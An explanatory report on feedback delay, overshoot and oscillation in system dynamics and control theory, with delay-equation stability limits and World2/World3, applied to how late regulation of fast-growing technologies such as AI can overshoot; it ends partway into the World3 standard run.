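# Overshoot and oscillation when technology governance responds late

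## Feedback, delay and overshoot

A system overshoots when some quantity in it passes a target or limit before a correction takes effect. It oscillates when the quantity then swings above and below that level. The swings may shrink (damped oscillation) or stay the same size (sustained oscillation). Both behaviours occur in machines, firms, fisheries and economies, and a common cause is delay. Whoever makes the correction may be acting on old information, or may act promptly but have to wait for the effect. Technology governance also involves delay. As a technology spreads, some of its effects do harm, and legislators and regulators can take years to respond.

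System dynamics is the study of how such arrangements behave over time. Jay Forrester, who came to management from engineering, founded it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1950s. Managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their appliance plants in Kentucky rose and fell in a three-year cycle. Forrester worked through the firm's hiring and layoff rules by hand and showed that its internal structure produced the swings independently of the wider business cycle. He later applied the method to cities and then to the whole world. His world model was the prototype for the more famous one Meadows, Meadows and colleagues described in *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

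### Stocks, flows and loops

A stock is an accumulated quantity, and a flow is the rate at which it fills or drains. A shower in an old house, with a long pipe between the mixer tap and the showerhead, has examples of both. The hot water in the tank is a stock, which the boiler fills and the shower drains. The tap's setting is also a stock, though less obviously, because it is the sum of all the turns anyone has given it, and the rate of turning is its flow.

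Stocks change slowly even when flows change abruptly. Donella Meadows (2008) points out in *Thinking in Systems* that a bathtub takes time to empty even when the drain is opened all the way at once. Similarly, a country cannot replace its furnaces and car engines overnight when the price of oil changes.

A feedback loop exists when the level of a stock affects the flows into or out of it. When a bather feels cold water and turns the tap towards hot, the water warms, the gap between the wanted and felt temperature shrinks, and the bather turns the tap less. If the water gets too hot, the bather turns the tap back. This is a balancing loop, a chain of effects that pushes a quantity back towards a target. In a reinforcing loop, growth causes more growth. Suppose a homeowner takes lodgers and spends the rent on fitting out more rooms, which bring in more lodgers and more rent. A stock that grows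 by 7 per cent a year doubles about every ten years.

### Delay, lag and gain

The long pipe imposes a pure delay. After the bather turns the tap, the water at the showerhead stays the same for some seconds, then changes all at once. A lag is a gradual adjustment. If the pipe were short but fed a small tank above the bather's head, hot water would mix with the cooler water already in the tank, so some warmth would come through immediately and the rest would follow gradually. That early warmth would show the bather that the turn was working. During a pure delay, the bather has no such evidence and may turn the tap again before the first turn has taken effect.

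How much harm this does depends on the gain, which is how strongly the correction responds to a given deviation from the target. In this example, the water starts at 18°C and the bather wants 38°C. The bather turns the tap every ten seconds, and the pipe delays the effect of each turn until just after the next one. Each turn changes the temperature at the mixer by a fixed share of the gap between 38°C and the temperature the bather feels then. The table gives the temperature at the mixer, rounded to whole degrees.

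| Share of gap corrected | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Turn 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 18 | 23 | 28 | 32 | 34 | 36 | 37 | 37 |
| A half | 18 | 28 | 38 | 43 | 43 | 41 | 38 | 37 |
| The whole | 18 | 38 | 58 | 58 | 38 | 18 | 18 | 38 |

Without the pipe, a bather who closes half the gap each time would go from 18°C to 28°C, 33°C and 35.5°C, and would never pass 38°C. The overshoot to 43°C comes entirely from the delay. With the pipe, a bather who corrects the whole gap each time swings between 18°C and 58°C indefinitely. Stronger corrections are unstable, with each swing larger than the last (the next section gives the boundaries). Senge uses the same example in *The Fifth Discipline*, with a ten-second delay, and concludes that the more drastically the bather turns the knobs, the longer the water takes to reach the right temperature.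 That is true only when the corrections are strong, since a bather who corrected a twentieth of the gap each time would still have the mixer at about 24°C after seven turns.

Real systems mix lags with pure delays, and it is hard to guess which one to change. *Thinking in Systems* models a car dealer who wants to keep ten days' worth of sales on the lot. She bases her orders on a five-day average of sales (a lag), makes up a third of any shortfall with each order (the gain), and waits five days for the factory to deliver (a pure delay). Sales then rise by 10 per cent and stay there. Her stock falls, she orders more, the cars arrive late and in excess, she cuts back too far, and the stock swings. Averaging sales over two days instead of five makes the swings slightly worse, if anything. Making up shortfalls over two days instead of three makes them much worse, but they die down quickly if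 she spreads the correction over six days.

The dealer's gentle corrections are a poor model for politics because they depend on demand that jumps once and then stays level. If demand kept growing, gentle corrections would leave her further behind every week. Meadows and colleagues argue that delays do serious damage only where the system is changing fast, and they compare this to driving. A driver can cope with the short delay between seeing the road and the car's response. A blindfolded driver who steers on a passenger's instructions faces a much longer delay and can drive safely only by slowing down. Exponential growth is like a car that keeps accelerating. If a quantity doubles every year and meets no restraint until two years after it passes its limit, it will by then be four times the limit.

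### Four shapes near a limit

The number of lodgers grows through a reinforcing loop, and the hot water they draw each day grows with it. The limit is how much water the boiler can heat in a day. The possible outcomes are those Meadows and colleagues named for the human population: it might keep growing, level off gradually, oscillate around some upper limit, or collapse.

Growth levels off smoothly if the owner checks the tank every evening and stops letting rooms as soon as the reserve begins to shrink. The correction is quick compared with the growth. If the owner learns of cold showers only from complaints at the end of each quarter, the house will already hold too many people. Some leave, the tank recovers, the owner hears of that late as well and lets too many rooms again. This is overshoot with oscillation. (A single overshoot followed by a smooth return is a milder version of it.)

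Collapse requires that the overshoot also lower the limit. Suppose that running the boiler at full power for months wears it down, so that it heats less water. Even the number of lodgers the house used to support is then too many. According to Meadows and colleagues, deer and goats without natural enemies overgraze their range, the soil erodes, and the land then feeds fewer animals.

Growth continues unchecked when the limit is far away, or when someone raises the limit each time before growth reaches it. No physical stock can grow forever, so the fourth shape describes growth only for a period. The 1972 book gives the example of American city centres, where skyscrapers and elevators removed the shortage of land and growth continued until transport became scarce.

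A small change in a system can turn a steady state into oscillation or collapse. The fishery model in *Thinking in Systems* has a fleet that grows by 5 per cent a year when profits allow, and a fish population that breeds fastest at middling density. In the first run, the fleet overshoots slightly and settles at a steady catch. In the second, the boats are a little more efficient, as if fitted with sonar, and the fleet, catch and fish population all oscillate. With a further gain in efficiency, both the fish and the industry nearly disappear. More efficient boats keep the catch per boat high as the fish become scarce, so profits hold up and the signal to stop investing is late and weak. The outcome depends on how quickly and strongly the balancing loop slows the fleet, and on the threshold below which the fish can no longer replace themselves. Late correction causes the overshoot, which leads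 to collapse if it pushes the fish population below that threshold.

That model uses invented numbers, and real outcomes can be less severe. New England's forests are in their third cycle of growth, overcutting, collapse and regrowth, because enough trees survived each time for the forests to grow back.

In *A Synopsis* of their book's thirty-year update, Meadows, Randers and Meadows give three causes of overshoot: rapid change, a limit, and a delay or mistake in the response. The speed of the change matters a good deal. The bather who corrected only a quarter of the gap had a target and a delay, but never overshot.

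### The delay in governing a technology

Four delays separate a harm from the effect of a rule against it, and each has a counterpart in the shower. The bather has to notice that the water is too hot, decide to act, turn the stiff tap, and wait for the pipe to clear.

Noticing a harm takes time because it has to occur and somebody has to trace it to its source. For some carcinogens, Meadows and colleagues put the delay between exposure and symptoms at up to twenty years. Legislatures, agencies and courts then take time to decide on a response, and Meadows and colleagues thought that political and social institutions almost never change ahead of a need. Putting a decision into force means writing the detailed rules, hiring inspectors and reaching the date from which the rules apply. The rules then take effect as firms comply and older products go out of use. This last delay can be the longest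 of the four. For example, a population may keep growing for as much as 70 years after average fertility has dropped below replacement.

The first and last waits behave mostly like lags, because evidence and compliance both build up gradually. A fixed date of application is closer to a pure delay. The waits add up, so a regulator that notices harm twice as fast gains little if the law takes five years to apply. People are at fault for some of the waiting, but not all of it. *A Synopsis* lists inattention, faulty data, false theories of how the system responds and deliberate efforts to mislead as causes of delay, along with momentum.

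Often more than one party is trying to control the same system. *To Shower or Not to Shower* (Morecroft, Larsen and colleagues, 1994) models two showers that share a limited supply of hot water. Each bather reacts to a temperature that the other is also changing, without knowing that the other exists, which makes the temperature much harder to control. Governments that regulate the same industry separately can talk to each other, but they may still mistake the combined effect of their actions for the effect of their own actions alone.

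### Collingridge's dilemma

So far, the length of the pipe has fixed the delay. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that the difficulty changes as a technology ages. Early on, society could still control the technology but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). It is as if the tap stiffened while the bather waited to feel the water. Waiting makes the harms quicker to notice but slows every later step. Writers on regulation often discuss this dilemma alongside the "pacing problem", the tendency of law to trail technology, as in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018).

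*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes, which the dilemma, taken literally, would make impossible. Some technologies were new but did harm through familiar pollutants, so regulators knew what to look for. In others, such as civil aviation and nuclear power, engineers and operators built precautions into the equipment and routines where failures might start. Pollution controls usually caught up only after a technology had spread, as with the millions of dirty cars already on the road. The article counts this as success provided the pollution does not cause sudden collapse or irreversible damage in nature. That condition separates the second shape from the third. The article is less hopeful about technologies that are diffuse and hard to define, including artificial intelligence.

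Collingridge proposed several remedies for the dilemma, including keeping several technical options open, favouring decisions that are easy to reverse, and choosing technologies that tolerate error. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma constantly but seldom read on to these remedies. The remedies make it easier to change course, but they do little to help anyone notice a problem sooner.

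In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) put more weight on timing. They argue that AI systems can gain new abilities without warning, and that by the time people understand the effects it may be too late to intervene well. They want regulators to be able to act early and at scale, and rules to adapt as information comes in. They compare this to pandemic lockdowns, which do the most good when there is the least evidence for them. The shower example suggests a reservation, because the third bather ended up alternating between 18°C and 58°C by responding strongly to poor information. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how fast the danger grows and whether the damage can be undone.

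For AI, the growing quantity is capability, the limit is the level that existing safeguards can handle, and the correction is the restraint that governments and developers apply once they notice trouble. Restraint might tighten early enough for capability to level off within the limit. It might come late, be severe, loosen as people become less alarmed, and then have to tighten again. An accident might destroy some of the institutions or trust that later correction depends on. Or safeguards might improve so quickly that capability never reaches the limit. Which of these four shapes should we expect when society responds late to AI capability?

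## The mathematics of correcting too late

In the shower example, a bather who closed a quarter of the gap at each turn never overshot, and a bather who closed the whole gap kept swinging indefinitely. Those two shares are the exact boundaries, as a little algebra confirms. Each turn reduces the gap at the mixer by a share s of the gap one turn earlier, because that earlier gap is the one the bather feels:

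next gap = present gap − s × previous gap

Suppose the gap is multiplied by the same factor z at every turn. Then z² = z − s. This quadratic has real solutions only if s is at most a quarter, and the gap then shrinks smoothly. If s is larger, the solutions are complex and the gap swings above and below zero, with the size of the swings multiplied by √s each turn. The swings shrink if s is below 1, stay the same size if it equals 1, and grow if it is above 1.

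Most corrections happen continuously rather than in separate turns. They have similar boundaries, but finding those boundaries requires a differential equation, which relates a quantity to its rate of change.

### A quantity that stays put

Consider a reservoir whose level, left alone, neither rises nor falls. It has stood 100 cm above its mark for some time when a keeper begins to correct it, draining or filling at a rate proportional to the deviation. Let u(t) be the deviation at time t, k the gain, and T the pure delay between a reading and the change in flow. Then

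u′(t) = −k · u(t − T)

where u′ is the rate of change of u. With a gain of 2 a year, a deviation of 100 cm calls for draining at 200 cm a year. If there were no delay, the draining would ease off as the level fell, and about 14 cm of the deviation would remain after a year.

With a six-month delay, every reading that takes effect in the first six months is the original 100 cm, so the level falls at a steady 200 cm a year and reaches the mark at month six. Over the next six months, the readings that take effect fall from 100 cm to zero, and the level drops another 50 cm. After a year the level is 50 cm too low, and it begins to rise only then. With a twelve-month delay, it would be 100 cm too low after a year and 150 cm too low after eighteen months.

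To find out whether such swings die away, try a solution of the form e^(λt). If λ is a negative real number, the deviation shrinks smoothly. If λ is complex, the deviation swings, and the swings shrink or grow according to whether the real part of λ is negative or positive. Putting e^(λt) into the equation gives

λ = −k · e^(−λT)

Wang (2014) found both boundaries stated in the literature without a derivation, and derives them from this equation with elementary mathematics in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*. A smooth return requires a real λ. Multiplying both sides by T and writing x for λT gives x · e^x = −kT. The left side is never lower than −1/e, the value it takes at x = −1, so a real solution exists only if kT is at most 1/e, about 0.37. Above that, every solution crosses the mark repeatedly.

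At the second boundary the swings neither shrink nor grow, so λ has no real part. Write it as iω, where ω is the speed of the swing in radians per unit of time. The equation then splits into two:

0 = k · cos(ωT) and ω = k · sin(ωT)

The first holds when ωT = π/2. The sine is then 1, so ω = k and kT = π/2, or about 1.57. A full cycle takes 2π/ω, which is 4T. At this boundary the correction is a quarter of a cycle late, so it pushes the level towards the mark for half the time and away from it for the other half. With a shorter delay, it pushes towards the mark for more than half of each cycle, and the swings die down. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) gives the same classification, with damped swings between the two boundaries and swings of unlimited size beyond the second.

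For a gain of 2 a year, swings begin at a delay of 2.2 months and instability at 9.4 months.

| Delay | kT | What the level does | Length of a full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.33 | Returns without crossing the mark | None |
| 6 months | 1.00 | Swings, each about half the size of the last | 28 months |
| 9.4 months | 1.57 | Swings of constant size | 38 months |
| 12 months | 2.00 | Swings, each about 1.4 times the last | 45 months |

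Only the product of gain and delay matters, so a keeper who halves the gain can tolerate twice the delay. The deviation dies away fastest at kT = 1/e, the threshold above which swings begin, where it shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 in every period of length T. A keeper with a one-year delay should therefore choose a gain of about 0.37 a year. A higher gain brings the level to its mark sooner, but the level takes longer to settle there. Wang notes that studies of how houseflies and tiger beetles chase their targets found the same value of kT. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) proves the π/2 limit for a model of interacting populations, and one of the regulator simulations later in the report is based on the same equation.

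### Why lags are safer than pure delays

In the reservoir, each reading took effect all at once. Suppose instead that the keeper's estimate of the level moves gradually towards the true level, closing the gap at a rate of 1/T. This lag has a mean delay of T. If the same total delay is divided among a chain of such lags, the chain behaves more like a pure delay as stages are added.

Guerrini, Krawiec and Szydłowski (2020), in *Bifurcations in economic growth model with distributed time delay transformed to ODE*, model an economy in which investments take varying lengths of time to complete. They replace the spread of completion times with one or two equal lags, which turns a delay equation into a set of ordinary differential equations.

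The same method gives the limits for the reservoir. At the edge of instability, the correction must still be a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, late. Each of the n stages delays a swing by an angle whose tangent is ωT/n and multiplies its size by the cosine of that angle. A single stage never reaches 90 degrees, so one lag can't make the reservoir unstable at any gain. Two stages must contribute 45 degrees each, so ωT = 2. Together they halve the swing, so the gain must be twice as large to sustain it, which gives kT = 4. Three stages must contribute 30 degrees each, which gives kT = 8/3, or about 2.67.

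| Kind of delay, with mean T | Swings begin at kT of | Instability begins at kT of | Mean delay at instability, for k = 2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lag | 0.25 | Never | Never |
| Two equal lags | 0.30 | 4.00 | 24 months |
| Three equal lags | 0.32 | 2.67 | 16 months |
| Ten equal lags | 0.35 | 1.79 | 10.8 months |
| Pure delay | 0.37 | 1.57 | 9.4 months |

With lags, swings begin at a slightly lower gain than with a pure delay, but they start to grow only at a higher gain, and with a single lag they never grow. Modeling all of a regulator's delay as pure therefore exaggerates the risk of instability, possibly by a factor of two or more, while modeling it all as one lag rules out the risk by assumption. Most regulation should fall somewhere between the two, because evidence and compliance build up gradually but laws often apply from a fixed date.

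The table holds only when the controlled quantity responds directly to the correction. In the model economy of Guerrini and colleagues, income and capital both adjust gradually, so a single lag is enough to produce a sustained cycle. For some settings, the economy can also become unstable as the lag grows, then stable again as it grows further. A very long lag averages over the swings, so the correction hardly reacts to them.

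### A quantity that grows by itself

Now suppose that water weed spreads in the reservoir, and the keeper's boats cut exactly as much as grows. This balance is precarious. A little extra weed produces extra growth that the boats don't remove, which produces more extra weed. Let x be the amount of weed above the balance, a its rate of growth, and b the additional cutting that the keeper orders for each unit of extra weed in a survey that is T old:

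x′(t) = a · x(t) − b · x(t − T)

The response b must exceed a, or growth wins even with no delay. To find the longest delay at which the balance holds, look again for swings of constant size. With λ = iω the equation splits into a = b · cos(ωT) and ω = b · sin(ωT). Squaring and adding the two gives ω² = b² − a², and so

critical delay = arccos(a/b) / √(b² − a²)

*Variable-delay feedback control of unstable steady states in retarded time-delayed systems* (2010) gives this formula in other notation and shows that the balance is stable if and only if b exceeds a and the delay is shorter than the critical delay.

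The critical delay is (1/a) · φ/tan φ, where φ = arccos(a/b). The fraction φ/tan φ is close to 1 when b barely exceeds a and falls towards zero as b grows, so the critical delay can approach 1/a but never reach it. A quantity that grows at rate a doubles in a time of 0.693/a, which makes the upper limit 1.44 doubling times. That is 5.8 months for a quantity that doubles every 4 months and 10.1 months for one that doubles every 7 months. Both doubling times are in the range that researchers have measured for AI capability.

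| Response b, as a multiple of a | Critical delay if the quantity doubles every 4 months | Critical delay if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Barely above 1 | 5.8 months | 10.1 months |
| 1.1 | 5.4 months | 9.5 months |
| 1.5 | 4.3 months | 7.6 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 6.1 months |
| 3 | 2.5 months | 4.4 months |
| 5 | 1.6 months | 2.8 months |

A stronger response shortens the permitted delay because the boats still have T months of orders to carry out when the weed returns to its balance. Those orders were based on surveys that showed too much weed, and the larger they are, the further they push the weed below the balance. Less weed also produces less growth to replace what the boats remove, which widens the shortfall further. By the time a survey shows the shortfall, the keeper has to make a bigger correction in the other direction.

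A weak response can tolerate more delay, but it corrects slowly because it is only slightly stronger than the growth. With b at 1.1 times a and no delay at all, an excess takes ten doubling times to halve, which is 40 months for weed that doubles every 4. If the delay is longer than 1/a, no choice of b works, because a weak response lets the excess keep growing, a strong one produces growing swings, and there is no safe range between them.

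Some quantities shrink without correction. Some pollutants, for example, break down by themselves, which the equation represents with a negative growth rate. *Variable-delay feedback control* shows that if this natural decay is at least as strong as the correction, no delay can cause instability. If the correction is stronger, *The strong unstable manifold and periodic solutions in differential delay equations* (2024) shows that it can still exceed π/(2T), the limit for a quantity that neither grows nor decays on its own, without causing instability. The choice of equation therefore depends first on whether a technology's risks grow, persist or fade when nobody acts.

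### How far growth goes before the response arrives

The critical delay concerns what happens around a balance over many rounds of correction. A simpler calculation gives the size of the first overshoot. If a quantity keeps doubling and nothing restrains it until some delay after it has passed its limit, it will by then exceed the limit by a factor of

2^(delay / doubling time)

A quantity that doubles every 4 months doubles six times during a 24-month delay, reaching 64 times its limit. If it doubles every 7 months, it reaches about 11 times the limit. Halving the delay to 12 months reduces these multiples to their square roots, 8 and about 3.3. Starting the response one doubling time before the quantity reaches its limit halves the peak, whatever the delay.

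These are worst cases, which assume that growth stays exponential and no part of the response works early. A response that builds gradually, as a lag, would slow growth somewhat from the start. The factor also applies only to the measured quantity, so a 64-fold rise in a measure of technical performance need not mean 64 times as much harm.

When the delay equals the 1/a limit, the quantity grows during it by an overshoot factor of e, or about 2.7. A response proportional to old readings can therefore hold a balance only if the quantity, left alone, would grow less than 2.7-fold before the response took effect. With a 24-month delay, only quantities that take more than about 17 months to double meet that condition.

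### Gentler correction

The easiest way to prevent swings is to lower the gain, which requires no new equipment or knowledge. This always works for the reservoir, because some gain is low enough for any delay. But if water keeps flowing in, a lower gain leaves the level permanently further above the mark. Suppose rain adds 20 cm a year. The level settles where the draining matches the rain, which is 10 cm above the mark with a gain of 2 a year and 40 cm above it with a gain of 0.5.

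For the weed, the response can also be too weak, because b must exceed a. With a 4-month doubling time and a delay of 3.5 months, b can lie anywhere between a and 2a. At a delay of 5.4 months, it must lie between a and 1.1a. The keeper would then have to know the weed's growth rate to within 10 per cent and set the response just as precisely, and a change in the weather would be enough to put the response outside that range. The theoretical limit on the delay for this kind of response is 1/a, but nobody could work close to it in practice.

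### Responding to the trend

A survey that finds 100 extra tonnes of weed shows a growing excess if the previous survey found 50 extra tonnes, and a shrinking one if it found 150. Engineers account for this with derivative action, which responds to how fast the reading is changing. The standard industrial controller, known as PID, adds together responses to the latest deviation (proportional), the sum of past deviations (integral) and the trend (derivative).

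If c is the strength of the response to the trend, the equation for the weed becomes

x′(t) = a · x(t) − b · x(t − T) − c · x′(t − T)

With b just above a, the limit on the delay rises from 1/a to (1 + c)/a. The strength c has to stay below 1. Otherwise any sudden change in the weed's growth would provoke an opposite change at least as large one delay later, then another, and the disturbance would never fade. Attention to the trend can therefore at most double the limit, to 2/a, which is 11.5 months for a 4-month doubling time and 20.2 months for a 7-month one.

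*Classical Stability Margins by PID Control* (2023) finds the same doubling in the phase margin, which is how far a response can slip behind the cycle before the loop becomes unstable. For the simplest self-growing process, derivative action raises the largest achievable margin from 90 to 180 degrees, and integral action adds nothing to it. Integral action is useful against steady rain because it keeps increasing the draining until the permanent excess has gone, but it relies on even older information to do so. *Delay Margin Achievable by PID Control*, a doctoral thesis on more complicated processes, similarly shows that for second-order systems the longest tolerable delay is the same with or without integral action.

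Following the trend makes a response more sensitive to errors in the readings. Weed that doubles every 4 months grows by 19 per cent in one month. If each of two monthly surveys can be wrong by 10 per cent, the measured change could be anything from a 3 per cent fall to a 45 per cent rise. Averaging over more surveys removes much of the error but adds a lag, which uses up some of the extra time that following the trend was meant to provide. *PID Control Design for First-Order Delay Systems via MID Pole Placement* studies a related trade-off for self-growing processes, between tolerating a longer delay and following a target closely.

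A more sophisticated rule of the same kind would not extend the limit. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) reports a result by Middleton and Miller that covers every linear controller whose rule stays fixed over time. For a process with one real growth rate a, the limit is again 2/a, and controllers exist that come as close to it as one likes. The limit applies to a single controller that must work at every delay from zero up to the longest. A controller built for one exactly known delay can exceed it, but only by using prediction.

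### Prediction

The classic method is the Smith predictor, which runs two copies of a model alongside the real process, one with the delay and one without. The controller acts on the copy without the delay, which shows the effect of each correction at once, so it doesn't repeat the correction. It also compares the delayed copy with the real readings and adjusts for any difference. A reservoir keeper with such a model would account for the 50 cm of draining already on its way and order less. If the model were perfect, the level would approach its mark as smoothly as it would without a delay, but later by the length of the delay.

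Prediction can't shorten the delay before the keeper learns of something unexpected, such as a storm filling the reservoir. It also needs an accurate model, which is why much of the later work on Smith predictors concerns robustness. *Design and Experimental Validation of a Robust Dual-Loop Smith Predictor Controller* describes one line of this work, including a predictor for an irrigation canal that outperformed conventional robust controllers.

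Simpler methods can also do better. Martelli (2007), in *Beyond the PI Controllers in First-Order Time-Delay Systems*, compared a Smith predictor with an ordinary proportional-integral controller and a design of his own. After a change of target, his controller applies a calculated correction and ignores the readings until the error is within a set band, then returns to feedback. For a given overshoot, his design had the lowest accumulated squared error. A keeper using it would calculate once how far to open the sluice, wait, and then make small adjustments.

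The original Smith predictor fails for the weed because any small difference between the model and the real weed doubles every 4 months, as the weed itself does. The keeper has to restart the forecast from each new survey, multiplying the surveyed excess by 2^(T / doubling time) and subtracting the effect of the cutting already on order. If this forecast were exact, the delay would drop out of the stability condition, and any b greater than a would satisfy it.

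However, the same multiplication enlarges errors. With a 24-month delay and a 4-month doubling time, a survey error of one tonne becomes a forecast error of 64 tonnes. Errors in the growth rate also distort the forecast. A keeper who believes the weed doubles every 4.4 months instead of every 4 will expect 44-fold growth over the two years instead of 64-fold.

This amplification comes from the process and the delay, and no choice of method removes it. *Lecture 7 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019), from LTH, the engineering faculty at Lund, gives a general argument about self-growing processes that extends easily to a pure delay. Any linear controller that holds the balance must pass some pattern of measurement error through to the controlled quantity, magnified by at least the overshoot factor, 2^(T / doubling time). A shorter delay or slower growth lowers this minimum, but better forecasting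 does not.

### How much margin engineers want

A real control loop needs more than theoretical stability because it always has errors and disturbances. The Lund lecture gives two rules of thumb. A controller has to act at a speed above the process's growth rate, a, and a delay T limits that speed to about 1.6/T. Both conditions can hold only if T is below about 1.6/a, which lies between the delay limit for a proportional response and the limit for the best linear response.

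A second approximation shows how performance worsens as the delay T approaches 2/a. Johansson's *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice* treats a delay as roughly equivalent to a process that first reacts in the wrong direction, at a characteristic speed of 2/T. With that speed, a bound from the Lund lecture implies that feedback must magnify some disturbances by a factor of at least (2 + aT)/(2 − aT). This factor is 3 at T = 1/a and infinite at T = 2/a.

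Gunter Stein (2003), who designed aircraft controls at Honeywell, called for a much larger margin in *Respect the Unstable*, an article based on his 1989 lecture. He starts from Hendrik Bode's conservation law, under which feedback reduces disturbances at some frequencies only by magnifying them at others. On a logarithmic scale, these effects cancel on average for a stable process, but for an unstable one the magnifications outweigh the reductions by an amount proportional to the growth rate. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt", which a designer can shovel from place to place but never get rid of. The designer can pile it only within the available bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which sensors, computers and moving parts respond reliably.

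His everyday example is a broomstick balanced on the hand. A short stick falls faster than a long one, but the person's reactions are no faster. Balancing becomes sharply harder when the stick is shorter than about a foot and a half, and nobody can balance a very short one.

The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, is a practical example. At some speeds, its nose would diverge at a rate of 6 per second if uncorrected, about as fast as a one-foot stick balanced on end falls over. The available bandwidth was about 40 radians per second, and the design called for good performance at frequencies up to 3 radians per second. From these three numbers, Stein calculates that any controller would have to magnify some disturbances by a factor of about 1.75. His own controller had a phase margin of about 35 degrees, while military specifications required 45. Several teams had looked for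 an acceptable design and found none. The aircraft flew only because it received an exemption, though it completed 374 test flights without incident.

Stein concluded that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate. This rule can't be converted exactly into a permitted delay, but using the Lund speed limit of 1.6/T as the bandwidth gives a maximum of 0.16/a. That is about four weeks for a quantity that doubles every 4 months and seven weeks for one that doubles every 7 months. These figures are rough, since Stein was writing about aircraft and reactors, whose failures kill within seconds, but they show that a comfortable delay is several times shorter than the longest possible one.

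### When the correction reaches its maximum

In the equations so far, the correction grows with the deviation without limit, and unstable swings grow forever. Real corrections have a maximum, since the sluice can open only so far and the keeper has a fixed number of boats. A correction saturates when it reaches its maximum, and what happens next depends on whether the quantity grows by itself.

For the reservoir, saturation limits the swings. In the extreme case, the keeper always drains or fills at the maximum rate M, depending on which side of the mark the last reading fell. When the level falls past the mark, the reading takes a time T to reach the keeper, and by then the level is M × T below. The keeper starts filling, the level reaches the mark after another T, and it keeps rising for a further T, to M × T above. The result is a limit cycle, a self-sustaining zigzag of fixed size, with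 a period of 4T. If M is 100 cm a year and T is one year, the level swings between 100 cm above the mark and 100 cm below it, however it started.

Less abrupt responses behave similarly. *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) models a root whose turning rate depends on the sine of its angle at an earlier moment, so the rate is bounded. For small deviations, the model reduces to the reservoir equation, with the same limit of kT = π/2 and the same period of 4T. In *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, Itkin (2026) proves that for an S-shaped response, the cycle starts at zero size at the critical delay and grows gradually as the delay increases. A regulator slightly past the critical delay would then see small, regular swings and might have time to react. A bounded swing can still be ruinous if it crosses a threshold for lasting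 damage, as the fishing fleet's did.

The weed is more dangerous, because its growth increases with its size and the boats' capacity does not. Let M now be the most additional cutting that the boats can do. Once the excess is greater than M/a, it grows faster than the whole fleet can cut, and no later response can bring it back. Because of the delay, the keeper must order full cutting earlier, while the excess is still below M/a divided by the overshoot factor. For a 24-month delay and a 4-month doubling time, that threshold is one sixty-fourth of M/a. A keeper who switches between maximum corrections in opposite directions gets a bounded cycle only if the delay is shorter than one doubling time. With a longer delay, the first full swing carries the weed past M/a.

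Stein points out that a limited correction can stabilise an unstable system only against disturbances that aren't too large. In his simulation of the X-29, small commands from the pilot produced a large but harmless overshoot. Slightly larger ones drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed, and the aircraft diverged. Investigators attributed the 1989 crash of a Saab Gripen prototype to oscillations of this kind. Engineers redesigned the control rules, but the Gripen had a second accident for similar reasons in 1993, and a further redesign succeeded.

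He explains the Chernobyl accident in the same way, though he warns that his account is highly simplified. At low power, more steam in the reactor strengthened the reaction, which produced more steam. This instability was milder than the X-29's, equivalent to balancing a ten-foot stick. But the operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods and switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. When the power began to rise, the controller inserted the three available banks of rods at full speed, but they moved too slowly and had too little effect. Power reached an estimated 100 times the rated capacity.

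The point of no return exists because the maximum correction is a fixed amount. There would be no such point if a measure could stop all growth regardless of the quantity's size. A government that could enforce a complete halt on a technology could therefore end its growth even if it acted late, but the technology would remain at the level it had reached when the halt took effect.

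## What World2 and World3 showed about delay

The reservoir keeper watches one quantity and has one way to correct it. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT applied the same ideas to the whole world in two computer models, World2 and World3, where population, industry, food, resources and pollution affect one another. Meadows and colleagues attributed the collapses in their World3 runs to delays between causes and effects. Delay makes the outcome worse in several runs, but Dutch control engineers soon found that World2 collapsed with hardly any delay, because its economy used up the resources that sustained it.

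### The two models

The models began with the Club of Rome, an informal association that the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei helped found in 1968 to study what its members called the predicament of mankind. Hecox (1976), in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, describes how Forrester attended the Club's meeting in Bern in June 1970, drafted a first world model within weeks, and expanded it into World2, the subject of his book *World Dynamics* (1971). World2's five main stocks are population, natural resources, industrial capital, agricultural capital and pollution. All have both an inflow and an outflow, such as births and deaths for population, except natural resources, which have only an outflow.

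A team of seventeen under Dennis Meadows then spent eighteen months turning World2 into World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*. World3 has about a hundred causal links. It represents one average population, one general resource and one class of long-lived pollutants, such as lead, mercury and stable pesticides, with no division into countries. Two reinforcing loops produce the growth. More people have more children, and more factories make more machines for new factories.

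World3 has delays in several places. Its population has an age structure, so a child can't become a parent until about fifteen years after birth. Pollutants take years to pass through air, water, soil and food before people fall ill. Families want fewer children as they grow richer, but this social adjustment may take a generation or two. Capital and farmland also respond slowly, since an economy needs time to turn steelworks into farms.

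### The standard run

For their standard run, Meadows and colleagues assumed no major change in human values or in the way the world economy had worked since 1900. The run roughly follows history from 1900 to 1970. Population rises from 1.6 billion to 3.5 billion, while industrial output, food and services per head grow exponentially. In 1970 about 95 per cent of the original resources remain, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use.

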